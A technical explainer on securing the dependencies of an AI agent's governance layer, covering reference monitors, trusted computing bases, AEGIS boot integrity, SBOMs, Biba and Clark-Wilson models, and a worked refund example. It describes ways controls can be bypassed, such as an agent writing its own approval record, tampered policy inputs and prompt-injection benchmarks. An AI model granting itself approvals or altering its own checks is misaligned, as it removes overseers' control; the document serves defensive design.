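# Dependency-Chain Integrity: Securing What an AI Agent's Governance Layer Relies On

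## Why a control is no more trustworthy than what it depends on

Dependency-chain integrity concerns whether anyone could have altered what a security control relies on to give the right answer: its code, its rules, the machine it runs on, and the records it reads. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. For an agent, the control is the software that decides whether each action may go ahead.

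Suppose a company lets an agent email contracts, with a control that allows each contract to go only to the address listed for that customer in the customer directory. An intruder gets into the directory and replaces one customer's address with his own. When the agent next tries to send that customer's contract, the control looks up the address, finds a match and allows the email. The contract goes to the intruder, which the control was meant to prevent, even though it worked as designed.

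*Agenra* (2026), a paper on a language for writing agent permissions, describes this kind of failure in its threat model. The program that checks each call in Agenra includes functions with mathematical proofs written in the proof language Lean. These proofs cover what the program does with an address once it has one, so they do not protect against a false directory entry. The application must supply sound lookup rules, correct tool descriptions, correct labels on data sources and a sound way of issuing approvals.

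### The parts of an agent's governance layer

A model by itself only produces text. That text can include tool calls, which are requests to do something outside the model, such as reading a file or sending a message. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context (the text it reads before each step), passes on its tool calls and applies permissions.

The governance layer is all the components that decide, enforce and record what an agent may do, and some of them usually sit inside the harness. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that act in the physical world, models the state of such a layer as four items: the policies in force, the surrounding context (including who has authority), the observations from the running system, and the interventions so far, such as approvals and rollbacks. Only the first item consists of rules, while the other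 three hold facts that the layer has to get from some source.

The governance layer's policy engine applies written rules to a proposed action and decides whether to allow it, deny it or escalate it, usually to a person. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists what a policy engine may need to read: the agent's definition, the steps it has taken so far, the step it now proposes, and any state it shares with other agents. A simple access rule needs little of this, but a rule against sending email outside the company after the agent has opened a confidential file needs the record of the agent's earlier steps. Someone who can delete an entry from that record can change the engine's decision.

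Some dependencies are easy to overlook. The same paper classes a rule about permitted operating hours as depending only on the agent's definition, because the definition determines the agent's risk class and the risk class determines the hours. But the rule also depends on a clock, so anyone who can set that clock can let the agent operate outside its permitted hours.

The enforcement point is where the policy engine's decision takes effect on an action. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor suspends the tool call, predicts the resulting system state, and checks it against the policy. If the policy forbids it, the monitor discards the projected state and returns an explanation to the agent, which can then try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one. The next check starts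 from that stored state, so a false entry in it can affect later decisions.

A runtime artifact is anything produced or loaded while the agent runs that a check may read, such as a settings file, a tool description, a memory entry, a log, an approval record, or the address that the directory returned in the opening case. A dependency is anything that, if altered, could change a policy decision or its effect. It may be a runtime artifact, a piece of code, a machine or a person.

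### Anderson's reference monitor

The principle is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared that one of them would write a program to take the machine over. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the answer of an expert panel. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. A mechanism that implements the idea has to meet three requirements:

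- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can change the mechanism, its answers are worth nothing.
- It must run every time. If the designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

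Anderson applied these requirements to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware provided a simple form of reference monitoring by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. That breaks the second requirement. The operating system could not itself qualify as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. It was also vulnerable to tampering, since testers had already broken into it several times.

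The report also lists what a reference monitor depends on: reliable identification of every user at all times, physical protection of the machine and its storage, protected communication lines, and working hardware. Even a flawless monitor will apply the wrong person's permissions if it has the wrong name for the person at the terminal, which is how the customer directory fails. Anderson also worried about the tools that build the software, such as compilers, a danger Ken Thompson made famous in 1984 with his rigged compiler.

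Agent designers still argue in Anderson's terms. *AgentKernel* (2026) criticises Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit because its policy engine is a library that runs in the same process as the agent, where other code can in principle bypass it. *AgentKernel* proposes a rival design, so the comparison is not disinterested, but the point applies to any control that shares a process with what it controls. *Kairos* (2026) argues that monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls receive only the actions that the agent declares, so they miss any effect that reaches the network by another route. *Kairos* instead puts its monitor at the host's input and output.

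### The trusted computing base

Anderson's requirements describe one mechanism, while the broader term "trusted computing base" covers every component whose failure could break the security policy. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, calls a component trusted if it has to work for the system to meet its specification. "Trusted" therefore refers to how much damage a component's failure would do, and a trusted component may be quite untrustworthy.

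If a component belongs to the trusted computing base, then by Lampson's rule so does everything it depends on, because nobody can guarantee that the component will work if those things do not. In the opening case, the policy engine depends on the directory, the directory on its database, and the database on the login system that prevents unauthorised edits. The administrators also belong to the trusted computing base. Lampson counts the security officers who authorise users among the parts of a system that people must trust, although he treats them separately from its hardware and software.

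Recent papers on agents differ in what they include in the trusted computing base. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes three parts: the code that intercepts proposed actions, the machinery that tracks where data came from, and the monitor that evaluates the policy. *Agent libOS* (2026) has a longer list that includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the human operator when accepting an approval. By Lampson's rule, the shorter list implies much of the longer one, because the interception code depends on the system it runs on. A reader who compares two products by the length of their lists may therefore prefer the one with the less complete list.

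*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* adds two equally important conditions. Its guarantee assumes that the written policy faithfully represents what the user wants. The guarantee also excludes any policy that lets an agent change the trusted computing base, for example by editing the policy itself. Without that exclusion, an agent could take only permitted steps and still remove the control that grants permission.

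### The integrity chain in AEGIS

Even when the parts of a trusted computing base are known, their state must still be verified. *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, 1996) describes how to do this for a personal computer as it starts up. A computer starts by running a series of programs, each of which loads the next, until the operating system runs. In ordinary machines of the time, no program checked the one it loaded. Designers of secure systems often declared the start-up programs trusted, which Arbaugh and colleagues thought gave users a false sense of security. Declaring them trusted was also unnecessary, since a machine can check most of that code.

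Their design, AEGIS, sorts the start-up process into levels. Level 0 is a small piece of permanent code together with the signatures and certificates it needs. Level 1 is the rest of the built-in start-up software (the BIOS), level 2 the expansion cards, level 3 the code that loads the operating system, and level 4 the operating system itself. User programs and network hosts make up level 5. Before a level hands over control, it computes a hash of the next level's code, a short value that in practice changes whenever the code changes. It then compares the hash with the value in a stored digital signature. Two lines express the whole scheme:

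I(0) = true

I(i+1) = I(i) AND V(i)(L(i+1))

Here I(i) stands for the integrity of level i and is either true or false. L(i+1) is the next level, and V(i) is the check that level i performs on it. The second line makes a level sound only if the level below is sound and that lower level's check came out true. Applying it three times gives

I(3) = V(0)(L(1)) AND V(1)(L(2)) AND V(2)(L(3))

If any term is false, the whole expression is false, even if every later check succeeds. Control may pass upwards only after the check has finished, because code that runs before it is checked has already had a chance to interfere.

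The same arithmetic applies to an agent's control, for example one with four levels where the check on the policy engine fails and the other checks pass.

| Level | Component | Check by the level below | Integrity, I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent start-up code | None (assumed sound) | True |
| 1 | Operating system | Passed | True |
| 2 | Policy engine | Failed | False |
| 3 | Rules file | Passed | False |

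In the last row, the rules file passed its check, but its integrity still evaluates to false because the policy engine that ran the check does not match any signed version. A tampered engine could report a pass for any file, so its report is not evidence that the rules file is intact.

The file may still be good, because "false" in the formula means only that the chain of proof is broken. At level 2 there is evidence of a difference, although an ordinary unsigned update could have caused it. At level 3 there is no evidence either way. An operator who restores the engine therefore need not discard the rules. The restored engine can check them again, and if they pass, level 3 is sound from then on, though decisions made in the meantime remain unproven.

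Anderson made a similar point about testing. He wrote that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, all one can state is that its security is unknown. Likewise, a broken chain does not prove that a system is corrupt.

Most real systems branch, including the IBM PC, whose BIOS starts each expansion card in turn and then takes control back. Arbaugh and colleagues therefore had to change the formula so that level 2 includes a separate check for every card and level 1, rather than the cards, checks level 3. An agent's policy decision has even more branches, because the engine may read the rules, an identity claim and an approval record for one action. By the same reasoning, the decision has a complete proof only if every branch that could change it has one.

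Even then, the added time was not much of an obstacle. The checks would have lengthened the start-up of a 90 MHz Pentium by about 0.17 seconds, according to an estimate based on published benchmarks and made before the prototype was finished.

### Why the chain needs a root of trust

In the AEGIS formula, each level from 1 upwards is trusted because something below it has checked it, but level 0 has nothing below it. Adding a level to check level 0 would not solve this, because the new level would need its own checker, and so on without end. Lampson describes the same regress when he traces what a computer depends on, from applications through processors and wires down to the behaviour of electrons. Having a higher level check level 0 does not help either, because the higher level's soundness depends on level 0.

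The chain therefore has to begin with a root of trust, a component that the designers assume is sound because nothing earlier checks it. The line I(0) = true states this assumption and is not based on any measurement. Arbaugh and colleagues explicitly assume that an adversary is unable or unwilling to replace the motherboard, the processor or the protected part of the BIOS. Level 0 does run a checksum on itself, but only to catch faulty memory chips. Somebody who replaced the code could replace the checksum routine too.

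Such an assumption is useful because it shifts trust to something that can be protected by other means. A locked room, for example, protects a chip quite well but does little for a rules file that several programs can edit over a network.

The drawback is that an error at the root affects everything that depends on it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) shows this for agent controls whose components hold signing keys. If an attacker obtains a key that the system accepts as the origin of a chain, every guarantee that starts from that key is lost, even if the later stages work correctly. An attacker can do less with a key from a stage in the middle. The key lets him impersonate that stage, but what he signs must still pass the other checks, including those on the component's role and on the stage before it.

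### What the principle does and does not cover

The principle concerns what anyone can guarantee about a control and doesn't predict whether the control will fail. A company may run a policy engine on an unchecked machine for years without a false decision because nobody attacks it. That record is some evidence about the threat, but little evidence about what the engine will do if someone alters the machine.

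The principle also sets only an upper limit on trust, so a control with sound dependencies can still be a bad one. Agenra's monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy writer forgot to include. A retrieval tool that works correctly can still return text that an attacker wrote. A passed hash check shows only that a component matches the version somebody signed, and Arbaugh and colleagues left the question of how to vet components before signing them for later work.

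A control can sit beside a complicated component without depending on it. Lampson gives the example of an elevator. Its scheduling system may be very complicated, but a simple brake stops the car whenever it goes too fast, and the brake doesn't rely on the scheduler. A fault in the scheduler can therefore send people to the wrong floor without endangering them. Designers can also deliberately remove a component from the trusted set. Lampson notes that if the orders in a purchasing system carry digital signatures, the database that stores them need not be trusted, because any change to an order would be detectable.

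Papers disagree about whether the AI model belongs in the trusted computing base. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that agentic systems build their trusted base on language models, which makes the base probabilistic, so the same prompt can give different results and no one can prove that a model will always enforce a policy. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts the model outside the trusted base. The model can produce any output, but no output takes effect until it passes deterministic checks.

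Most of the disagreement goes away once we identify the inputs to a particular decision. A model that only proposes actions cannot change whether an address is on a list, but a model that tells the policy engine whether a message contains personal data can directly change the decision. That classifier is therefore a dependency, wherever it appears in the architecture diagram. AOS concedes that some of its policies use such classifiers, and for those it claims only to enforce whatever follows from the classifier's output.

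### False allows and false denials

A control can fail by allowing an action that the policy forbids, as with the misdirected contract, or by denying one that the policy permits. A false allow is a failure of integrity, which in Lampson's terms means control over how information changes and how resources are used. A false denial is a failure of availability, the prompt provision of a service.

A governance layer can fail by allowing a forbidden action or by blocking permitted work, and the two failures have different dependencies. If the enforcement point lets nothing pass without a decision, a power cut that stops the policy engine blocks all work but cannot cause a forbidden action to be approved. Lampson therefore says that the power supply must be trusted for availability. Similarly, the database of signed orders can lose an order but cannot forge one. An operator concerned only with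 false allows can leave both off the list of critical dependencies, but a hospital's ordering system also has to stay available, so its operator has to include them.

A missing record can make a control wrongly block an action or wrongly allow it, depending on how the rule is written. If the rule requires an approval before a payment goes out, losing the approval record blocks an approved payment. If the rule allows every payment except those to suppliers on a blocked list, losing a supplier's entry allows payments to that supplier. Failing closed, which means refusing an action when a check cannot be completed, turns many possible false allows into false denials. It does not help when an entry is missing from the blocked list, because the check still completes normally on the incomplete list.

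Kairos argues that a monitor that can only answer yes or no will either refuse some legitimate work or release some attacks, because it can only approximate where data came from and nobody can specify in advance everything the user intends. Kairos tries to reduce this tradeoff by holding an action's effects in a staging area and deciding on them only when they are about to become final. The agent then has to be told of any refusal, or it will continue as though the effect had taken place.

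False denials can weaken security as well as slow people down. Lampson illustrates this with a traffic light whose safety rule is that conflicting roads never get a green light at once. A light that stays red in every direction satisfies the rule, but drivers eventually lose patience and start to ignore the light. Similarly, if a governance layer keeps refusing legitimate work, the people who can switch it off may do so.

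## Listing everything a policy decision depends on

To protect a governance layer's dependencies, an operator first needs a list of them. The operator can build it by picking one decision and tracing it backwards, from its effect to everything that could have changed it. This works better than starting from an architecture diagram, which includes components whether or not they affect a decision and usually leaves out small things such as settings files.

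### Tracing a refund backwards

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that can request refunds. The shop's rules require a recorded human approval for any refund above $200 and forbid refunding more than the customer paid. A customer asks for $400 back, a supervisor clicks "approve" in the support console, and the agent calls the refund tool. The policy engine allows the call, and the payment service sends the money.

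The trace has four steps:

1. Write down the exact effect. Here, the payment service sends $400 to a customer's card.
2. List what the engine ran or read to reach its answer, including whatever determined which rule applied.
3. For each item, find out who can write it, who vouches for it, when the engine reads it, and whether altering it could cause a false allow.
4. Repeat the questions for whatever each item itself depends on.

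"Who can write it" means every person or program that the current permissions allow to write it, which may be more than the designers intended. Someone vouches for an item by giving evidence that it is right, such as a signature or a review. If nobody does, the item is only a claim by whoever wrote it.

For the refund, the engine checks which agent is calling. It uses the tool description, the text and labels that came with the tool, to identify the call as a refund. It then compares the amount in the call parameters with $200, looks for an approval record, and compares the amount with the order record. The engine's code follows the rule file throughout. The decision therefore has seven dependencies, counting the enforcement point as part of the engine's code.

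| Dependency | Who can write it | Who vouches for it | When the engine reads it | Could altering it cause a false allow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine code | Engineers with release rights | The reviewer of each release | At start-up | Yes, the engine could allow every call |
| Rule file | Policy administrators | A second administrator | At start-up and after each change | Yes, someone could raise the $200 limit |
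| Agent identity | The login service | The login service | At the start of the session | Yes, if it names an agent with a higher limit |
| Order record | The sales system and support staff | The sales system | At each refund call | Yes, a false price permits too large a refund |
| Call parameters | The agent | Nobody | At each refund call | Yes, if the payment service receives a different amount |
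| Approval record | The support console and the agent's own process | Nobody | At each refund call | Yes, a false record takes the supervisor's place |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | The engineer who installed the tool | When the agent connects to the tool | Yes, the call might not count as a refund |

Every answer in the last column is yes, so the shop can use the column of writers to decide where to begin. The approval record comes first because the agent's own process can write it. The harness keeps approvals in the same session folder as the agent's working notes, so any tool that can save a file there can also save an approval. Approval records aren't signed, so the engine cannot distinguish a false one from one that the console wrote.

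The agent also writes the call parameters, as it should, because the engine treats them as a request and tests them against the rules. But the engine treats the approval record as evidence that someone other than the agent agreed. If the agent can write that record too, it can in effect grant itself permission. This can happen without anyone attacking the shop. For example, the agent might misread a supervisor's "let me look into it" as consent and save an approval.

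The shop may want to score all seven dependencies before spending money on them, but it can fix this one immediately by letting only the approval service write approvals.

Tracing the decision also reveals a gap in the rule. Two refunds of $200 each need no approval, because neither is above the limit. Closing the gap requires adding up earlier refunds, which makes the record of those refunds an eighth dependency.

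### The four inputs of a policy on paths

*Policies on Paths* is the subtitle of *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, which gives a formal version of such a list. It defines a policy as a function of the four inputs introduced earlier:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The number is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. Most practical policies return only 0 or 1. The inputs are:

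- A, the agent's identity, with its registered purpose, owner, risk class and tools, and a hash of its definition.
- P, the path so far. For each completed step it holds the type of step, what went in and what came out.
- s*, the proposed step. It has a type and an input but no output, because it has not run yet.
- Σ, the state that the engine keeps across all agents, such as which of them have opened confidential data.

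The function has to be deterministic, so that an auditor who has the same inputs can reproduce the decision. This also gives operators a way to test an inventory. They can store the inputs on their list and rerun old decisions from them. If a rerun gives a different answer, something is missing from the list. Rerunning the operating-hours rule at midnight, for instance, would reveal that it depends on the clock. The test finds only dependencies that have changed since the original decision, so it would miss a directory entry that was false both times.

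When several policies apply, the engine combines their results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Suppose the refund policy finds an approval and returns 0, while three other policies return 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The score is 1 − (1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.6. If the engine blocks anything above 0.5, it blocks the refund. If somebody tampers with the record used by the policy that returned 0.5, so that it returns 0 instead, the score drops to 0.19 and the refund goes out. Under this scheme a decision depends on the inputs to every active policy and on the blocking threshold, even though the refund rule mentions none of them.

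The engine can decide a policy before the task starts if the policy depends only on A. It can do this for three of the paper's eight examples, which check that the agent's definition still matches its registered hash, that the required documentation exists, and that the time falls within permitted hours. The engine has to decide the other five during the task because they depend on the path, the proposed step or the shared state. These policies require a check for personal data before the agent uses any, require approval before high-risk agents act externally, restrict the sending of sensitive data, keep separated information apart, and cap the number of steps.

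Even the results of early checks can go out of date. An agent that starts five minutes before closing time passes the check and may then run for hours, and one that rewrites its own instructions after starting still counts as intact until its next task. The shop can check its engine code, rule file, agent identity and tool description in advance with the same risk, but the order record, call parameters and approval record may change until the moment of the call.

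Only three of the seven refund dependencies fit neatly into the formula. The agent's identity belongs to A, the call parameters to s*, and the approval to P, where it counts as a step. The order record appears in P only if the agent looked the order up earlier. The engine code and rule file are the function itself, so they cannot be among its inputs. The tool description takes effect before the function runs, because it determines what type of step s* is. The paper warns that a compromised engine could approve prohibited actions, but someone who lists only the four inputs will overlook the engine.

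The paper's approval policy is also too coarse for refunds. It allows an external action if any human approval appears earlier in the path, and the suggested compact version stores only a yes or no. Once a supervisor approved a $210 refund, the policy would also allow a $400 one later in the same task. The engine needs to read which order and amount the supervisor approved. The paper reports no experiments, and at least two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, a company whose product implements the framework.

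*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime for agents and names two further things to weigh for each action, the agent's current permission mode and where its tools came from. Both belong in the inventory. A correct rule file may not help if somebody can switch the agent to a mode that needs fewer confirmations.

### Software bills of materials

The shop can trace its own records, but it probably bought the policy engine and cannot see what is inside. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to solve this problem by giving a nested list of the software's components in a format that programs can process.

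The current official guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in July with 17 partner organisations. It specifies 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, signature, date and the tool that generated it. The other eight describe each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components. The hashes are new since the 2021 edition and let a buyer check that an installed component is the one listed.

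The guidance also covers how to compile the list:

- It should include every component, including the components of components. The 2021 edition asked only for the top level.
- If the author leaves a field empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.
- Each new release should come with a new SBOM.

CISA gives a good test of completeness. The buyer should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in a component missing from the list does not affect them. The guidance creates no new requirements, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to supply an SBOM.

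A signed SBOM shows that nobody has altered the list since its author signed it, but not that the list is complete. To prove how the supplier built the engine, the shop would need a separate signed build record. The guidance also lets authors leave out files that aren't code, though they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. A fully compliant SBOM could therefore omit the shop's rule file. It will also omit the order, the approval and the call parameters, which do not exist when the supplier releases the software.

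The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), known in English as *SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements*, provides an additional, voluntary list for AI systems. It groups its elements into seven clusters: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. Several of these help with agents. The entry for a model includes a hash of its weights, the infrastructure cluster lists the tools the system uses, and the system cluster describes how data flows between components and to outside services. The working group considered an element for how autonomously a system acts but decided against a separate one, partly because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently. The list also has no separate element for system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives)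 or skills (packages of instructions and code an agent can load).

### Extending the list to agents

Researchers have proposed several kinds of agent bill of materials to fill these gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes one that requires a hash of the system prompt and a record of its source. It also has fields for the agent's initial memory, each tool's permissions, and a signature on each tool's manifest. Operators who rent a model from a company such as OpenAI cannot hash its weights, so Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate binding the model's name to a particular version. Operators then depend on the provider's honesty instead of their own measurement.

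Chu supports the proposal with the case of a compromised email tool server that secretly added a recipient to outgoing messages. Chu claims that such attacks are "structurally undetectable" without this kind of inventory. That seems too strong, because a log of outgoing mail would have shown the extra address. An inventory could reveal an altered tool before it sent anything, but only if the operator can hash the code that runs. When someone else hosts the server, the operator usually sees only the tool's description.

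The tool's description matters too. If the supplier relabels the refund tool as an "account adjustment", the $200 rule could stop applying without any change to the package name or version. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) addresses this for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its inventory records each tool's name, description and parameters, which parameters are high-risk, and any validation or approval hooks.

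*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records each skill's hash, declared permissions, dependencies on other skills, trust score and known flaws. It uses CycloneDX, one of the two common SBOM formats, so existing security software can read the record. The declared permissions are still only the developer's claims, so an operator has to compare them with what the harness actually lets the skill do.

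*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) comes closest to the refund table. It describes one deployed configuration, including its tools, reachable data, approvals, credentials and memory, and refers to ordinary SBOMs for package details. A reviewer can compare two versions and see, for example, that the new release can reach the customer database. *AgentFlow* (2026) argues that the relations between parts, such as which agent can call which tool and which guard protects a high-impact action, matter as much as the parts themselves. The shop's problem is that the agent can write the approval record, and a list could include the agent, the session folder and the record without showing this relation.

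A buyer cannot yet demand that every supplier follow these proposals. Chu provides a schema and a validator but calls the agent bill of materials a concept, and lists generating one automatically among the open problems. For now, most operators will have to combine a supplier's SBOM with a table they make themselves.

### What an inventory misses

Indirect dependencies are easy to miss when they are data or people. The supervisor who approves the refund first looks at the order on her screen. If the order record is false, it misleads both her and the engine, so her approval is not an independent check on the price. Asking the supervisor how she decides will reveal this dependency, which a code scanner will miss.

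If the support agent asks a second agent to look up the order, the policy decision also depends on the second agent's tools and memory. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* leaves open how much of the second agent's history should pass back to the first. It also points out that a script written by the model may count as a single step, in which case only the script's start and finish are visible to the engine.

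A list made at release time also misses whatever the agent loads later. The blog post *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain* explains that a prompt can lead an agent to choose a tool, which can bring in new code, services or agents. Self-installing skills have the same effect. Chu cites research showing that one malicious entry in a shared registry can spread to every agent that automatically installs from it. The post proposes a "context bill of materials" that tracks these changes but gives no format. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes a component that monitors a running system for modules loaded late and for drift in its environment.

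Monitoring shows an operator what has already loaded, which may be too late to stop a refund. A stricter option is to have the harness block any tool or skill that isn't on the approved list. This removes some of the flexibility people use agents for, so a shop might apply it only to agents that can move money. Frequent updates cause a related problem for cloud software. CISA warns that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer, and suggests making snapshots available on request through an API.

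Agents that nobody registered are harder to find, because an inventory usually starts from the register. The documentation policy in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* rejects an agent without a registered owner or purpose, but only if the agent reaches the engine. If an employee in the shop's finance team sets up his own agent that bypasses the engine and gives it his payment login, no rule about agents will apply to it.

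The shop can find such agents by starting from the payment service. It lists every credential the service accepts and every program that has recently used one, then compares both lists with the register. An agent that uses a person's login may appear in the log as that person, so the shop also has to ask staff whether any agents use their logins, or give agents separate credentials and block automated use of personal ones.

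### When to stop tracing

Everything on the list depends on something else, and by Lampson's rule the chain continues down to the hardware. Two questions settle whether to go further from a given item:

1. Could someone alter it and change the decision without failing a check already on the list? If not, stop.
2. If so, is a named person willing to accept it as a root of trust, with a written reason why other protection is enough? If so, record the name and the reason, and stop. Otherwise, continue with whatever the item depends on.

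Support staff can edit the order record and no check would detect the change, so the shop next traces the order database, then the accounts that can change the database, and then the company's login service. The trace stops at the login service, which the head of security accepts as a root because a separate team runs it and every administrator needs a hardware key. If the engine instead checked receipts signed by the payment processor, the order database could no longer cause a false allow, as with Lampson's signed orders, but the shop would have to trace the processor's signing key.

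The answer to the second question can never be the agent, because the rule exists to restrain it. The trace therefore cannot stop at the approval record while the agent's process can write there. The shop has to move the record somewhere the process can't write before it can finish the list.

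## Rating the chain and finding its weakest link

The shop now knows which seven items a refund decision depends on, but not how much it can trust the decision. A control is no more trustworthy than what it depends on, and the shop can make this exact in two ways. It can sort the dependencies into levels and give the decision the lowest level among them. Or it can estimate the chance that each dependency is intact and calculate bounds on the chance that the whole chain is intact.

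### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation developed the method of levels in a 1977 report. Most work on computer security at the time aimed to stop secrets from flowing down to people with low clearances. Biba considered the reverse problem, which is to stop unreliable data from flowing up into the files and programs that people rely on. He gave an integrity level to every subject (a running program, or the user it acts for) and to every object (such as a file). His strict rule has two parts:

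- A subject may read only objects at its own level or higher.
- A subject may write only to objects at its own level or lower.

A payroll program therefore can't read a figure from a file that any visitor can edit, and a visitor's program can't edit the payroll file.

The strict rule also prevents a lot of harmless reading. Biba's low-water-mark rule lets a subject read anything but then lowers the subject's level:

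new level = min(old level, level of the object it read)

A program that starts at level 3 and reads a level 1 file drops to level 1, the minimum of the two. It can no longer write to files at level 2 or 3, even if it ignored what it read. If there are only two levels, true and false, taking the minimum is the same as the AND in the AEGIS formula.

To use either rule, the shop has to decide each item's level. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a kind of label that fits the inventory well. It is the set of everyone who could have written the data. If Ann and Bob can write to one record, and Bob and Carol can write to another, all three may have influenced anything made from both. The refund decision's label is therefore everyone in the "who can write it" column, including the agent.

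The agent stays in that set even when the approval record is out of its reach, because it also writes the call parameters. Biba's strict rule would bar the policy engine from reading the agent's request, and the low-water-mark rule would lower the engine to the agent's integrity level at the first call. Every policy engine has this problem, since its job is to read requests from untrusted programs.

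### What the low-water-mark rule costs

Agents lose their level in the same way. An agent that reads one untrusted web page has to work at that page's level for the rest of the task, which may rule out the action the user wanted. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, measured the effect on office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. In their system, a model that reads untrusted data drops to the privilege of the data's source. To simulate the worst case, they forced any part of the agent that read a planted instruction to treat that instruction as its task. They tested each model in 735 attacked runs.

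| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the rule | Attacks that succeeded with it | Tasks completed without the rule | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

The rule stopped every attack, but the agents completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks. That is a large loss for an agent that mostly does harmless work.

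*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to rules of this kind, because agents without them often ask a person to confirm each consequential action, and benchmarks do not count those interruptions. When Kolluri and colleagues counted them, even a basic system of integrity and secrecy labels reduced confirmations by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. Labels might therefore save work for a shop whose supervisors already confirm every refund.

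### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Neither of Biba's rules gives data a way to move to a higher integrity level. Businesses need one. For example, a bank turns deposit slips that any customer can fill out into account balances that it relies on. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a model of how this works. Researchers held a three-day workshop in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

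Clark and Wilson divide data into constrained items, which the business relies on, and unconstrained items, such as text a customer types into a form. Only certified procedures may change constrained items. To certify a procedure, a person examines it and vouches that it always leaves the data in a valid state. A procedure that accepts unconstrained input must, for every possible value, either convert it into valid constrained data or reject it. The model also requires separation of duties: the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

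This solves the call-parameter problem. The policy engine can act as a certified procedure that accepts any amount and order number, checks them against the rules and the order record, and rejects any that don't match. It can then read the agent's request without dropping to the agent's integrity level.

Validation isn't enough to secure the approval record, because an approval's value depends on who gave it. A procedure can check that the record names a real supervisor, the right order and the right amount, but a forged record can contain all of these.

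Costa and colleagues built a modern mechanism similar to the certified procedure into FIDES, their system for running agents. When the agent needs information from an untrusted document, it can ask a separate model that has no tools and can give only restricted answers, such as yes or no. The policy may then let the agent use the answer in a consequential action, because a yes or no can't carry malicious instructions. But the answer can still be false. If the question is whether the supervisor approved the refund, a wrong answer costs the shop $400. A policy should therefore accept such answers only where a wrong one would do little harm.

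A person can also raise the level of data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks for the agent. The user can approve the ten resulting actions one at a time, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry out every task in it. Endorsing the email saves nine interruptions, but the user has to spot a bad task among the ten before seeing what action the agent would take.

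Each of these routes adds something to the trusted computing base. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between queries, notes that policies written separately for each tool can express requirements that a simple comparison of levels can't, but that the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

A product can also protect a business's data without following the Clark-Wilson model. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product that protects financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duties, yet failed Clark and Wilson's rules. If a supplier's product fails those rules, a buyer should ask what policy it enforces instead, because that policy may still be sound.

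### Putting probabilities on the refund

Levels can't tell the shop whether one bad record matters more than fifty slightly doubtful ones. For that it needs probabilities. Let p(i) be the chance that dependency i is intact when the engine uses it for a refund. Then

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − p(i))) ≤ chance that all are intact ≤ smallest p(i)

The upper bound holds because the dependencies can't all be intact unless the weakest one is. In the lower bound, 1 − p(i) is the chance that dependency i is corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt can't exceed the sum of these chances, because the sum counts cases where several are corrupt more than once. The "max" only keeps the lower bound from being negative.

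Both bounds hold even if the dependencies don't fail independently, which is useful because they probably don't. For example, one stolen administrator password could let an intruder change both the rule file and the engine's code.

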